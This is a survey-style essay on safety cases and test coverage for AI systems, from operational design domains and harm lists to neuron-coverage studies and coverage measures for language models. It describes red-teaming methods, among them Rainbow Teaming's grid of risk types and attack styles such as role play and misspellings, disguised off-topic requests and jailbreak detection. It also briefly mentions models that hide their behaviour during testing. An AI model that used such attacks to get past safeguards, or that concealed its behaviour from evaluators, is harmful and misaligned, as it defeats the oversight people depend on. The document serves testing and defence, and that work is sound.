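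Developers of the most advanced models nevertheless have good reasons to make a case for safety before they know how the models will be used. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall every copy when someone discovers a dangerous use. And a model that hid its behaviour during testing would undermine the evidence for every system built on it. Habli and colleagues accept this. They compare dangerous capabilities to a "common cause failure", a single fault that can affect many systems at once, and say that developers should show with high confidence that models don't hide their behaviour or undermine oversight in any context.

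Under their pattern for a general-purpose model, the developer therefore takes each capability in turn and argues either that it cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The list of capabilities is shorter than a list of uses, but someone still has to show that it is complete. The developer also still has to consider context when saying what would be unacceptable. Habli and colleagues point out that a model that explains how to make a biological weapon does harm only if someone has the intent and the resources to use the information.

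Bloomfield and Rushby write that general-purpose AI "must be assured independently of specific applications or contexts", but they also think that assurance is impossible without knowing the context and its hazards. The disagreement is partly about what developers are trying to show. They need a list of uses to show that a model is safe in general, but not to show that it lacks one named capability.

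### Lists of harms, attacks and uses

In practice, testers use lists they can write now, and many start with harms. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) judges models against a list of 11 prohibited uses: illegal activity, child abuse content, hate and violence, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, adult content, political campaigning, privacy violations and tailored financial advice. It gives the list to another model, which checks whether each response complies.

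The list has obvious gaps. It includes tailored financial advice but not tailored medical or legal advice, and has no entry for encouraging a user's delusions. A tester could fit some of these under "physical harm", but might not think to write prompts for them. A model could therefore refuse the test prompts in all 11 categories and still do harm that isn't listed. The entries also overlap, since a phishing email could count as fraud, economic harm and illegal activity. Some entries reflect one company's policy, which another company might not share.

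*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) searches for harmful prompts across a grid of 100 cells, which pairs ten kinds of risk, such as criminal planning and self-harm, with ten styles of attack, such as role play and misspellings. A language model takes a prompt from one cell and rewrites it to fit another. The target model answers the new prompt, and a third model judges whether the answer is more unsafe than the answer to the prompt already in the second cell. If so, the new prompt replaces the old one.

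After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2-chat 7B, a small model its developer had trained to be safe, about 92% of the prompts in the grid produced unsafe answers. A full grid here is evidence against the model's safety, and it shows how widely the failures spread across the listed risks and styles.

Samvelyan and colleagues then used the method to improve the model. They produced 15 full grids, trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them and tested it on the other three. Only about one of these 300 unseen prompts, three for each cell, still worked. When they ran the search again on the retrained model, it found successful prompts for 39% of the grid, even though a coverage argument based on the earlier tests would have looked strong.

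Both sets of tests used the same 100 cells, so the problem was the uniformity assumption and not a cell missing from the list. The model refused three prompts in a cell, but a search aimed at its new weaknesses found another prompt in the same cell that it answered. The retraining still helped a great deal, and larger models from 2026 might do better, but the result shows that a few passes in each cell establish little about the rest of the cell.

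A filled grid can also exaggerate the variety of the tests. Its categories overlap, so a single trick may work in many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues discard rewritten prompts that are too similar to the originals. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike. The number of successes also depends on the judge. In a separate test on 100 specific harmful requests, the method succeeded on 41 according to one automated judge and only seven according to another.

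Real conversations provide a different kind of list. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to learn how people use its Claude models without staff reading their conversations. A model summarizes each conversation, for instance by the task the user wanted done. The system then groups similar summaries, and a model names the groups and arranges them into broader categories. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, the system put 94% in the right category.

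Clio sorted a million Claude.ai conversations into thousands of groups. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of the conversations, but people also asked Claude to interpret dreams, plan traffic systems and run Dungeons & Dragons games. A committee listing uses from scratch would probably have missed some of these. Tamkin and colleagues say that tests before release can likewise check only for "issues we think to look for".

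Clio also revealed gaps in Anthropic's existing safeguards. The company's automated filters often missed sexually explicit material when a user asked for a translation, and they flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful. In another case, many accounts were asking for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they were part of a coordinated scheme. A list of single-conversation tests cannot cover that hazard, however long it is.

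A list built from observed use is still incomplete. The published results cover only individual customers of one service, and other collections of conversations have a noticeably different mix of requests. Clio also drops small groups of conversations to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on that privacy, gives the example of dropping groups with fewer than 50 conversations. With that cutoff, a use that occurs once in 25,000 conversations would appear about 40 times in a sample of a million, so it would be dropped or merged into a broader group. On a service with ten million conversations a day, the same use would occur about 400 times a day. Anthropic turns off the cutoff for safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can still miss a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a pattern is absent.

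Aviation engineers face a similar limitation when they derive a domain from records. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving an ODD entirely from data, so that engineers don't have to rely on experts to think of every condition. But engineers can't use the data to find conditions that nobody has recorded.

Collecting more conversations helps less when the remaining problems are rarer. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an example from Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars. Suppose one system has 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 faults, each of which appears once in 100 billion uses. Both fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen nearly all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. If the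 unlisted uses of a language model follow the second pattern, people will keep finding new uses to add for as long as they maintain the list.

A full grid can therefore support the claim that testers tried every kind of prompt on a stated list, and it can help them find kinds they neglected. Any failures recorded in it show some of the kinds of prompt that the model handles badly. Developers can also replay samples of real conversations to estimate how often the model fails.

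### One model in two deployments

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to handle returns. The model can look up an order, request a refund or pass the customer to a member of staff. One filter blocks messages that aren't about orders, and another checks replies before customers see them. The model's developer also sells access to it through an open interface, where buyers write their own instructions and connect whatever tools they like.

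The shop can define a precise operating domain for refunds. Before paying, an ordinary program checks five things: whether the order exists, whether it arrived within the last 30 days, whether the refund is £50 or less, whether the money will go back to the original card, and whether the shop has already refunded the order. Engineers can test all 32 combinations of yes and no answers, along with values on either side of each limit. They can also read the code to confirm that nothing else affects the decision. If the program is the only route to the payment system, the shop can claim that the assistant will never pay a refund that breaks these rules, whatever the customer types. This is a micro-ODD in the sense of Bloomfield and Rushby. But the program can't stop the assistant from promising a £500 refund in writing.

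The shop can also make a weaker claim about what the assistant tells customers. Its written returns policy provides an oracle for many answers, and its customer population is fairly stable. The shop can list the situations in the policy and check that the tests include each one. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) recommends making such rules explicit and giving them to the AI in a usable form. But customers can phrase a question in more ways than the shop can test, so passing one test per situation doesn't show that every answer will be right. The shop would have to estimate an error rate from a sample of real messages.

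Staying on topic is harder than the job description suggests. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave models written instructions for 21 narrow roles, such as scheduling medical appointments, and asked them unrelated exam questions. They also disguised the questions as requests that belonged to the role. Three of the more capable models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, answered an average of 12% of the plain questions when they should have refused. For the disguised questions, the results for the same models give an average of 83%. (The paper's introduction says 70.72%, but that is the increase in percentage points.)

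One Mistral model did much better. It refused nearly all the plain questions and 76% of the disguised ones, but also more than a quarter of the legitimate requests. Reminding the models of their role or of the real question improved the results considerably. The study tested open-weight models from 2025 or earlier without external filters, so it doesn't show how well the shop's system would perform. It does show that a paragraph of instructions isn't enough to establish the boundary of a domain, so the shop would need separate evidence for its filters.

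| Claim | Shop's returns assistant | Open interface |
|---|---|---|
| No refund breaks the payment rules | Yes, for every message, if the payment program is the only route | No, because customers choose their own tools and rules |
| Answers are rarely wrong | Yes, as an error rate for this shop's customers | Only for a stated group of users and tasks with checkable answers |
| The model stays on topic | Only as a measured rate, with separate tests of disguised requests | No, because there is no set topic |
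| The model refuses harmful requests | For the kinds and styles tested | For the kinds and styles tested |
| The model is safe in every use | No, and the shop doesn't need to claim it | No, because nobody can list the uses |

The developer of the open interface can still define a domain for parts of the service that don't depend on what people ask. It might claim that every request passes through a filter, that the service cuts off accounts after a set number of violations, or that no agent runs for more than an hour without approval. Conventional testing can support these claims, but none of them establishes that the filter recognizes harmful requests.

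The developer can also limit a claim about the model to stated conditions. For example, it can report an error rate measured on English questions about retail policies, with no access to outside tools. The shop could use that figure in its safety case if it showed that its own customers and settings met those conditions. If the shop later let the assistant read customers' emails or change delivery addresses, it would have to extend the operating domain and test the new actions before relying on the old safety case.

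## Neuron coverage and the studies that tested it

Nobody can list everything people might ask a general-purpose model, but a neural network has a fixed number of units, and anyone with access to the network can record how strongly each unit responds to each test. In 2017, researchers began using these records as a substitute for code coverage, mostly on small networks that classify images. Other researchers soon tested whether the new coverage measures were closely related to finding failures.

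Researchers hoped that coverage figures could support a safety case. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes testing as a way to build assurance for networks too large for mathematical proof. Huang and colleagues reason that high coverage suggests the tests exercised more of the network's behaviour, so the network has "a lower chance of containing undetected bugs".

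### Counting active units

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage. A unit counts as covered if at least one test pushes its output above a threshold t. If N is the set of units and T is the set of tests,

neuron coverage = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

The formula printed in the paper says "for all" tests, but its text makes clear that one is enough.

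Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use a tiny network that shows how the count works. It takes two numbers, x and y, and has two hidden layers of three units each. Every unit replaces a negative total with zero. The totals in the first layer are

A1 = 4x + y, A2 = −2y, A3 = −x + y

and those in the second layer are

B1 = 2A1 − 7A2 + A3, B2 = 3A1 + 6A2 − 5A3, B3 = −A1 + 4A2 + 9A3

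| Test (x, y) | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 | Covered so far (t = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 5 of 6 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 6 of 6 |

Three tests are enough for 100% coverage. If the threshold is 1 instead of 0, the same tests cover only A2, B1, B2 and B3, so coverage is 67%.

Pei and colleagues measured coverage on 15 networks, including three that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. When the outputs in each layer were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the threshold was set at 0.75, the 10,000 MNIST test images covered 57.7% of the units in the smallest of these three networks, 76.4% in the next and 83.6% in the largest. The smallest network classified over 98% of the images correctly, although 22 of its 52 units never passed the threshold.

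They also compared neuron coverage with code coverage. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code for every network but never covered more than 34% of the units. For the three networks that classify everyday photographs, ten inputs covered 1.5% or less. Neuron coverage can therefore distinguish a small set of tests from a large one when code coverage is already at 100%. That is an advantage, but it doesn't show that tests with higher coverage find more failures.

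*DeepXplore* is also a method for generating tests. It takes several networks that do the same job and alters an image until one of them disagrees with the rest, while trying to activate units that no earlier test has activated. In one case, it slightly darkened a picture of a road, and a driving network that had correctly steered left then steered right, into the guardrail. It found thousands of such disagreements without anyone having to label the images.

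### Finer ways of counting

A single threshold records only whether a unit's output exceeded it. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed several measures that compare a unit's output with the range of its outputs on the training data, or with the outputs of other units in its layer.

- Multisection coverage divides this range into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. If k is 5, tests that produce outputs of 1, 3 and 3.5 reach two of the five sections.
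- Boundary coverage counts the regions outside the training range, one below 0 and one above 10. An output of 12 covers the upper region. A variant called strong activation coverage counts only the upper regions.
- Top-k coverage counts the units that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

It isn't obvious what a good score on some of these metrics would be. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) found that the standard test images for four image classifiers reached between 0.6% and 5.6% of the boundary regions. Low scores are expected when test images resemble the training images. To reach 100%, testers would have to push every unit outside the range of values it took in training, which might require images that no camera would take.

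Sun and colleagues considered neuron coverage too easy to satisfy and adapted MC/DC, the aviation criterion that requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. In their version, called sign-sign coverage, the condition is a unit in one layer and the decision is a unit in the next. Two tests cover a pair of units if both units' totals change sign from one test to the other and no other unit in the first unit's layer changes sign.

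In the tiny network, the tests (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) cover the pair A1 and B1. A1's total goes from 0.4 to −1 and B1's from 0.8 to −14, while A2 and A3 keep their signs if a total of zero counts as positive. The same two tests also cover A1 and B3. No other two of the three tests cover any pair, so a test set with 100% neuron coverage covers only two of the nine pairs between the hidden layers. Usman and colleagues saw a similar gap on LeNet-1, a small digit classifier. The MNIST test images reached 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, but less than 6% sign-sign coverage.

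*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, 2018) introduced surprise adequacy, which measures how different a test is from the training data. It compares the outputs of all the units in a chosen layer, not the images themselves. One version estimates how likely the test's outputs are, given the training data. The other finds the nearest training example in the same class, then divides the distance to it by the distance from that example to the nearest one in a different class. If those distances are 2 and 4, the surprise is 0.5.

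To turn this into a coverage figure, testers divide the range of surprise values into sections, often 1,000, and count those that contain at least one test. They also set an upper limit, because a very surprising input may be irrelevant, such as a picture of an apple given to a system that reads traffic signs. Kim writes that a good test is "sufficiently but not overtly surprising". Retraining networks on inputs sampled by their surprise improved accuracy on deliberately misleading images by up to 77.5%.

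### Checking the measures against failures

The first problem with neuron coverage was that a small number of inputs could bring it to 100% or close to it. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) reports an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which 25 random inputs achieved close to 100% coverage. In their own experiments, Sekhon and Fleming needed only two inputs to cover every unit in LeNet-1, and they kept finding failures after coverage had reached 100%.

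Much of the difference between this result and the low figures in *DeepXplore* probably comes from the threshold. Usman and colleagues tested LeNet-1 with the same 10,000 images at each threshold. Coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0, 62% at 0.2, 31% at 0.5 and 24% at 0.75. Pei and colleagues had reported 57.7% for their own LeNet-1 with the same images and a threshold of 0.75. A regulator given one of these percentages would learn very little without knowing how the tester trained the network, scaled the outputs and chose the threshold.

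Other researchers asked whether coverage is related to robustness, a network's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone changes the input slightly. An image slightly altered to cause a mistake is called an adversarial example. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 image classifiers and retrained each one on three sets of adversarial examples, which gave them 100 networks in total. They then compared eight coverage measures with estimates of robustness, including an estimate of how much an image must change before the network gets it wrong.

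Networks with higher neuron coverage were slightly less robust on that estimate, with rank correlations between −0.16 and −0.29. Most of the other measures showed no significant relationship. Dong and colleagues also found that retraining with adversarial examples that raised coverage more did not produce larger gains in robustness. They suggest that retraining can in effect produce a new network, whereas fixing a bug in ordinary software leaves most of the program unchanged.

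The first of these results is less damaging to neuron coverage than it sounds. Dong and colleagues used one test set for all the networks trained on a given collection of images, so the differences in coverage came from the networks, not the tests. The result therefore doesn't show whether coverage can identify the better of two test sets for one network, which is what a tester usually wants to know.

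In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues took standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that encouraged the examples to activate more units. The resulting test sets revealed fewer defects, their images looked less natural, and the networks' answers were more biased towards particular classes. These results suggest that coverage is a poor guide to test quality, since raising it made the tests worse.

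In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) examined whether coverage rises simply because there are more tests, a problem Inozemtseva and Holmes had studied in ordinary software. Researchers had previously added adversarial examples to a test set, seen coverage rise, and concluded that coverage responds to adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues repeated this on the network ResNet-20, starting with 5,000 ordinary images that gave 58.5% multisection coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

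They then fixed the test set size at 1,000 inputs. For each of nine networks, they made 500 sets, each a random mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs, and checked whether sets with more adversarial inputs had higher coverage. They repeated this for each suitable way of making adversarial inputs, which gave 29 cases. The table counts the cases with a rank correlation of at least 0.4, which Chen and colleagues call moderate.

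| Measure | Cases with a correlation of 0.4 or more |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0 of 29 |
| Multisection | 1 of 29 |
| Top-k | 2 of 29 |
| Boundary | 3 of 29 |
| Strong activation | 5 of 29 |
| Surprise, by distance | 5 of 25 |
| Surprise, by likelihood | 13 of 29 |

Some correlations were strongly negative. For one driving network, multisection coverage had a correlation of −0.99, so test sets with more adversarial images almost always had lower coverage.

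Surprise by likelihood did much better, with correlations above 0.9 on the digit classifier and on one of the driving networks. But these results depended heavily on the upper limit. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to leave out roughly the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the correlations for the digit classifier fell from about 0.9 to between −0.23 and 0.08. For ResNet-20, they fell from a range of 0.54 to 0.71 to about −0.85. Testers have no established way to choose this limit.

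The study also compared coverage with the network's error rate on test sets made only of ordinary inputs. No measure reached a correlation of 0.4 on any network. The correlations were low partly because the sets contained few mistakes and varied little in how many they had, so the result is weak evidence that the measures are useless on ordinary inputs. It still shows that the good results for surprise came from deliberately altered inputs.

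In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan and colleagues retrained networks on failures that raised coverage and found that the networks did not improve steadily as coverage rose. Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated the work with more networks and larger images in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) and got the same result. They also retrained networks separately on failures that activated new units and failures that did not. If coverage identifies the more valuable tests, the first group of networks should have been better, but the two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 quality measures. For two of those measures the p-value was about 0.08, so a small difference remains possible.

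### Replies and newer measures

Defenders of the general approach can fairly say that these studies used adversarial examples as a stand-in for faults, and that coverage was meant to encourage variety. Pei and colleagues have some evidence that it does. In three experiments on digit images, their search changed the images by 7% to 30% more on average when it tried to raise coverage. It also found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements between the networks. They consider this a good trade because many disagreements may be near-copies of the same mistake. Coverage itself rose by only one or two percentage points, so a tester looking at the percentage would hardly have noticed the difference.

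Another response has been to look for better things to count. Sekhon and Fleming proposed counting combinations of three units, two in one layer and one in the next. These are much harder to cover than single units. On three networks that classify digits, 550 generated inputs covered an average of 98.5% of the units but only 31% of the combinations. There are also very many combinations, with 651,720 in a network of a few hundred units.

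*NPC* (2022) replaces the paths through a program with the paths by which a network reaches its decisions. Causal coverage uses statistical tests to find which units influence each other, then measures how far the test inputs exercise those relationships. Both methods are meant to restore the connection, lost in simple neuron coverage, between an internal event and the decision that follows.

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, a measure that uses no thresholds. It measures how the outputs of a whole layer are spread out and how they vary together. For each pair of units in a layer, testers calculate the covariance, which is large in magnitude when both outputs vary a lot and tend to move in the same direction or in opposite directions. They average the absolute values over each layer, then add up the averages for all layers. Yuan and colleagues reported that Neural Coverage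 outperformed earlier measures.

Jinhan Kim, who had introduced surprise adequacy, and four co-authors challenged this measure in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), pointing out that it can fall when testers add tests. If two tests give a unit outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

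Yuan and colleagues had suggested updating the score only when it rises. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If 10 and −10 come first, the score is 100, and 5 and −5 are ignored. If 5 and −5 come first, the score is 25 and then rises to 62.5. In experiments on real networks, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so there is no equivalent of 100% and no obvious point to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues reply that coverage of a network isn't directly comparable to code coverage and that developers should simply try to raise it. Kim and colleagues agree that the measure can still guide a tool that generates tests.

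Kim and colleagues also question the evidence that the measure works better than its rivals. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a more diverse test set should have higher coverage, and checked which measures ranked the sets in that order. This check judges measures by how well they track diversity, but it is unclear whether diversity on this scale reveals more failures.

### Why unit activity does not track correctness

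The comparison with code is still popular. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) argues that tests that run more of a program's statements are more likely to find a problem, and applies the same idea to active units. But nobody decides what a unit should do in the way a programmer decides what a line of code should do, because training adjusts the unit's weights to reduce the network's total error.

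A unit also takes part in many decisions. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of images in a digit classifier with 268 units. Each image activated about 84 units. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active units on average, and two images of different digits shared 46. They present this as support for neuron coverage, since different digits activate somewhat different units. But the overlap also means that more than half the units active for an 8 might be active for a 4 as well. Once the 8 has covered those units, testing the 4 adds no coverage for them, even if the network misclassifies it.

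A network's output depends mostly on how its units combine. To explain why ordinary testing misses failures, Pei and colleagues imagine a network that distinguishes faces from cars and has one unit for noses and another for the colour red. It might mistake a clown for a car because of the red nose. Their own measure, neuron coverage, would miss this too, because an ordinary face covers the nose unit and a red car covers the red unit before anyone tests a clown. A network with 268 units has about 5 × 10⁸⁰ possible patterns of active and inactive units. Many can't occur, but neuron coverage checks only whether each of the 268 units has been active. Most networks are also less tidy than this example. Pei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one can't always match a unit to a particular object or property.

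The coverage figure can change even when the network's behaviour doesn't. In the tiny network, A1 never rises above 1 in the three tests, so it isn't covered when the threshold is 1. Suppose an engineer doubles the weights leading into A1 and halves the weights leading out of it. A1 now reaches 2, and coverage rises from four units to five. But the units in the next layer still receive the same numbers, so the network gives the same answer to every input. This rescaling makes no difference when the threshold is 0, but coverage fills up almost immediately at that threshold. The rescaling does change Yuan and colleagues' layer-wise measure.

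Voas's first condition, that a test must run the faulty line, has no clear equivalent in a neural network, because a network's mistake often has no single location. It may come from thousands of weights that are each slightly unsuitable for the image, in units that are also active for many other images. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results, that adversarial images tend to produce outputs in the same ranges as ordinary images, so the measures don't distinguish the two.

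### Finding failures, ranking tests and certifying a network

Neuron coverage measures have been most useful for finding failures, though searching for inputs that activate new units is probably not the most efficient way to find them. Yang and colleagues found significantly more failures with methods that directly calculate how to change an image to increase the network's error. But the two approaches found different failures, and retraining on those from either one did not repair those from the other, which is a reason to use both.

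A team still needs a way to tell whether a test has found a failure. *DeepXplore* relies on disagreement between networks for this. Sekhon and Fleming observed that this method missed cases in which all the networks made the same mistake and flagged some correct answers as failures.

Using coverage to choose between two test sets requires more evidence. A team would have to show that, for its own network and a fixed number of tests, higher coverage goes with more failures. In Chen and colleagues' study, surprise by likelihood met that standard on five of the nine networks, but only with a particular upper limit and on mixtures that included adversarial inputs. To check this for a new network, a team needs inputs with known right answers, and if it has enough of them, it can count the failures directly. Coverage may therefore be most useful for deciding which unlabelled images a human should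 label.

Certifying that a network has no failures would require much more than a good correlation. Even if coverage ranked every test set perfectly, we would not know how many failures the best set had missed. Certification would need a form of the uniformity assumption, that if the network handles one input correctly, it will also handle any other input that adds nothing to coverage. Sekhon and Fleming's result for LeNet-1 contradicts this assumption. Two inputs covered every unit, so no further input could add coverage, but many further inputs still caused failures.

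A developer can accurately describe its tests in a safety case with a neuron coverage figure if it states the threshold and the counting method. The list of units is complete, whereas the list of conditions in an operational design domain can omit some. But the figure shows only that the tests activated the counted units, and none of these studies provides a way to infer from this that the network is safe.

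## Coverage measured inside language models

Most of the evidence against neuron coverage comes from small networks that classify images. Language models are much larger and process their input differently, so the same measures might work better or worse on them. Researchers have tried several of these measures on language models. Other researchers count something closer to ideas, such as "violence" or "legal advice", instead of individual neurons.

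### The old measures on new models

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, in which each token draws on information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both parts produce many numbers, and a tester has to decide which to count as units. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, count the final output of each part and the step just before it. They leave out the queries, keys and values, which are the intermediate results that attention uses to calculate its output.

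A unit also produces a separate output for every token. Ren and colleagues average these outputs over the whole text, so each test gives one number per unit. Averaging keeps the calculation manageable but can hide a high output on only a few tokens. If a unit outputs 10 on one token of a 20-token prompt and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.5, which is below a threshold of 0.75.

The study tested seven measures: neuron, multisection, boundary, strong activation and causal coverage, and two versions of Neural Coverage. It excluded some measures that count combinations of units because the computation they require grows too quickly. The models ranged from ALBERT (12 million parameters) to LLaMA (7 billion), and the tasks included sorting news stories, translating and summarizing.

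The main classification experiment started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. Ren and colleagues made small changes to these texts, such as typing errors and replaced words, to produce two more sets of the same size. The changes left the model's answer the same in the "noisy" set and made it wrong in the "erroneous" set. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" in one question had no effect, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed the answer. If coverage responds to errors, the erroneous texts should increase it much more than the noisy ones do.

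The table shows how many percentage points each set added for decoder-only models, the type that includes GPT-2 and LLaMA.

| Measure | Added by noisy texts | Added by erroneous texts |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Multisection (100 sections) | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causal | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Across all models and measures, erroneous texts added only 0.32 percentage points more coverage than noisy ones. (The paper also gives this figure as 0.28, and its table averages about 0.23.) Some of the differences were statistically significant, including those for causal coverage in all three types of transformer, but they were too small to be very useful. A tester who saw boundary coverage rise by 22 points couldn't tell whether the new texts had exposed 5,000 errors or none.

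The measures were better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues took a small sample of the original texts and padded it with slightly altered copies until it was as large as the full set. They also made a larger padded set. A good measure should rank the original texts highest, then the larger padded set, then the smaller one. The measures produced this order in 26 of 33 combinations of measure, setting and model on the classification tasks, and in 44 of 55 with translation and summarizing included. Many of the exceptions involved Neural Coverage or low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.25, for example, all three sets reached 100% neuron coverage on the model BERT.

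A similar test compared three sets of texts: one drawn from a single category, one half that size also drawn from a single category, and one of the full size split between two categories. The measures ranked them correctly in 30 of 33 cases. Coverage could therefore help an assessor notice when a developer has padded a test set with near-copies or drawn it from too few categories.

Coverage also helped somewhat in the search for failures. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 originals and counted how many caused errors. Random changes produced 1,589 errors. Keeping changes that raised neuron coverage produced 1,604, and using neuron, boundary and strong activation coverage together produced 2,045. The combination therefore produced 29% more errors than random changes, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, but none of its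 results support that figure. As with image classifiers, the measures were more useful for finding failures than for showing that few remained.

### Telling attacks from ordinary prompts

Chatbot developers worry less about a typing error that changes a news story's category than about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tested five coverage measures on jailbreaks, using four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They wanted a measure that rose little when testers added paraphrases, rose a lot when they added attacks, and behaved consistently across models.

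Zhou and colleagues started with 1,500 ordinary questions. Adding 500 paraphrases raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by an average of 3.2% of its original value, while adding 500 attacks raised it by 15.2%. Another measure, which counts distinct patterns of the most active units, rose by 33% in both cases because almost every new prompt produced a new pattern. They concluded that neuron coverage and top-k coverage worked best.

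The researchers also replaced 500 of the ordinary questions, keeping the number of prompts the same. Replacing them with attacks raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by about 11% on average, while plainly worded harmful requests made almost no difference. This suggests that coverage depended more on the attacks' unusual wording than on their subject. Attacks also raised coverage in two models that had no safety training to get around. The researchers did not test harmless questions in the same attack templates, which would be needed to separate the effect of wording from that of subject.

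Zhou and colleagues then used the same information to build a detector that predicts whether a new prompt is an ordinary question or an attack. For each prompt, they counted the active units in the attention part of every block. The smallest model has 12 blocks, so this gives 12 counts per prompt. They trained a small neural network on the counts from 2,500 ordinary questions and 2,500 attacks.

The detector's accuracy averaged 93.61% over three models and six collections of prompts, four of them from sources it had not trained on. On Llama 2, it caught all the attacks in one of those four collections and 86% in another. It was less reliable on Pythia, where it flagged as attacks about 18% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a collection of ordinary questions. A common filter that flags improbable text did much worse overall, missing every attack in two of the collections.

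A detector can work well without showing that a model has been tested enough, because it only has to decide whether a prompt resembles the attacks in its training data more than the ordinary questions. A coverage argument has to justify a conclusion about prompts that nobody has tried. Suppose a team tests 500 attacks that all use the same role-play trick, and the model refuses every one. The detector might identify all 500 correctly, and neuron coverage might rise by 15%, but the team couldn't infer from either result whether the model would refuse attacks that use a different trick.

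To measure adequacy, coverage would have to distinguish a set of attacks that finds most of a model's weaknesses from one that misses them. Zhou and colleagues did not make this comparison; they compared attacks with ordinary questions and paraphrases. They also found that coverage separated the types of prompt best at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. This is useful for a detector, which can block the prompt early. In a safety case, the detector could support a claim about how often it catches particular kinds of attack, but the developer would still need an oracle to judge the model's answers.

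### Coverage of known harms

Most of a language model's units have little to do with safety, so counting them all can obscure the relevant information. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, describe a four-step method that aims to count only what is relevant to safety. RACC stands for "representation-aware coverage criteria", and an earlier version of the paper called it RACA.

The tester first collects a calibration set of about 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly across the categories of harm to be tested. The tester then runs the model on each prompt and records its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text at a given layer. Wei and colleagues average the coverage scores from four layers near the middle of the model.

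RACC then applies principal component analysis. This standard method finds the direction in which the hidden states differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. RACC keeps the first 64 directions and treats each as a safety concept.

The tester can then score any new prompt. If h(x) is the hidden state for prompt x, μ is the average hidden state of the calibration set and vⱼ is the jth direction, the score is

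fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, the average was (2, 1) and the direction was (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with hidden state (7, 6) differs from the average by (5, 5), so its score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.

Finally, RACC turns the scores into six coverage figures:

- Feature coverage is the share of directions on which at least one prompt scores above 5.
- Top-k coverage is the share of directions that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt.
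- Intensity coverage divides the range of scores for each direction into ten intervals and counts those the prompts reach.
- Cluster coverage sorts the calibration prompts into 32 groups and counts the groups that are nearest to at least one test prompt.
- Pair coverage counts the pairs of directions on which a single prompt scores above 2.5 for both. With 64 directions, there are 2,016 pairs.
- Boundary coverage counts the groups that have at least one test prompt nearest to them but far from their centre.

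Wei and colleagues started with a set of harmful prompts and added the same number of prompts of four different kinds. They did this for three models and two benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench. The table gives the average percentage change in the six RACC measures and in five neuron coverage measures.

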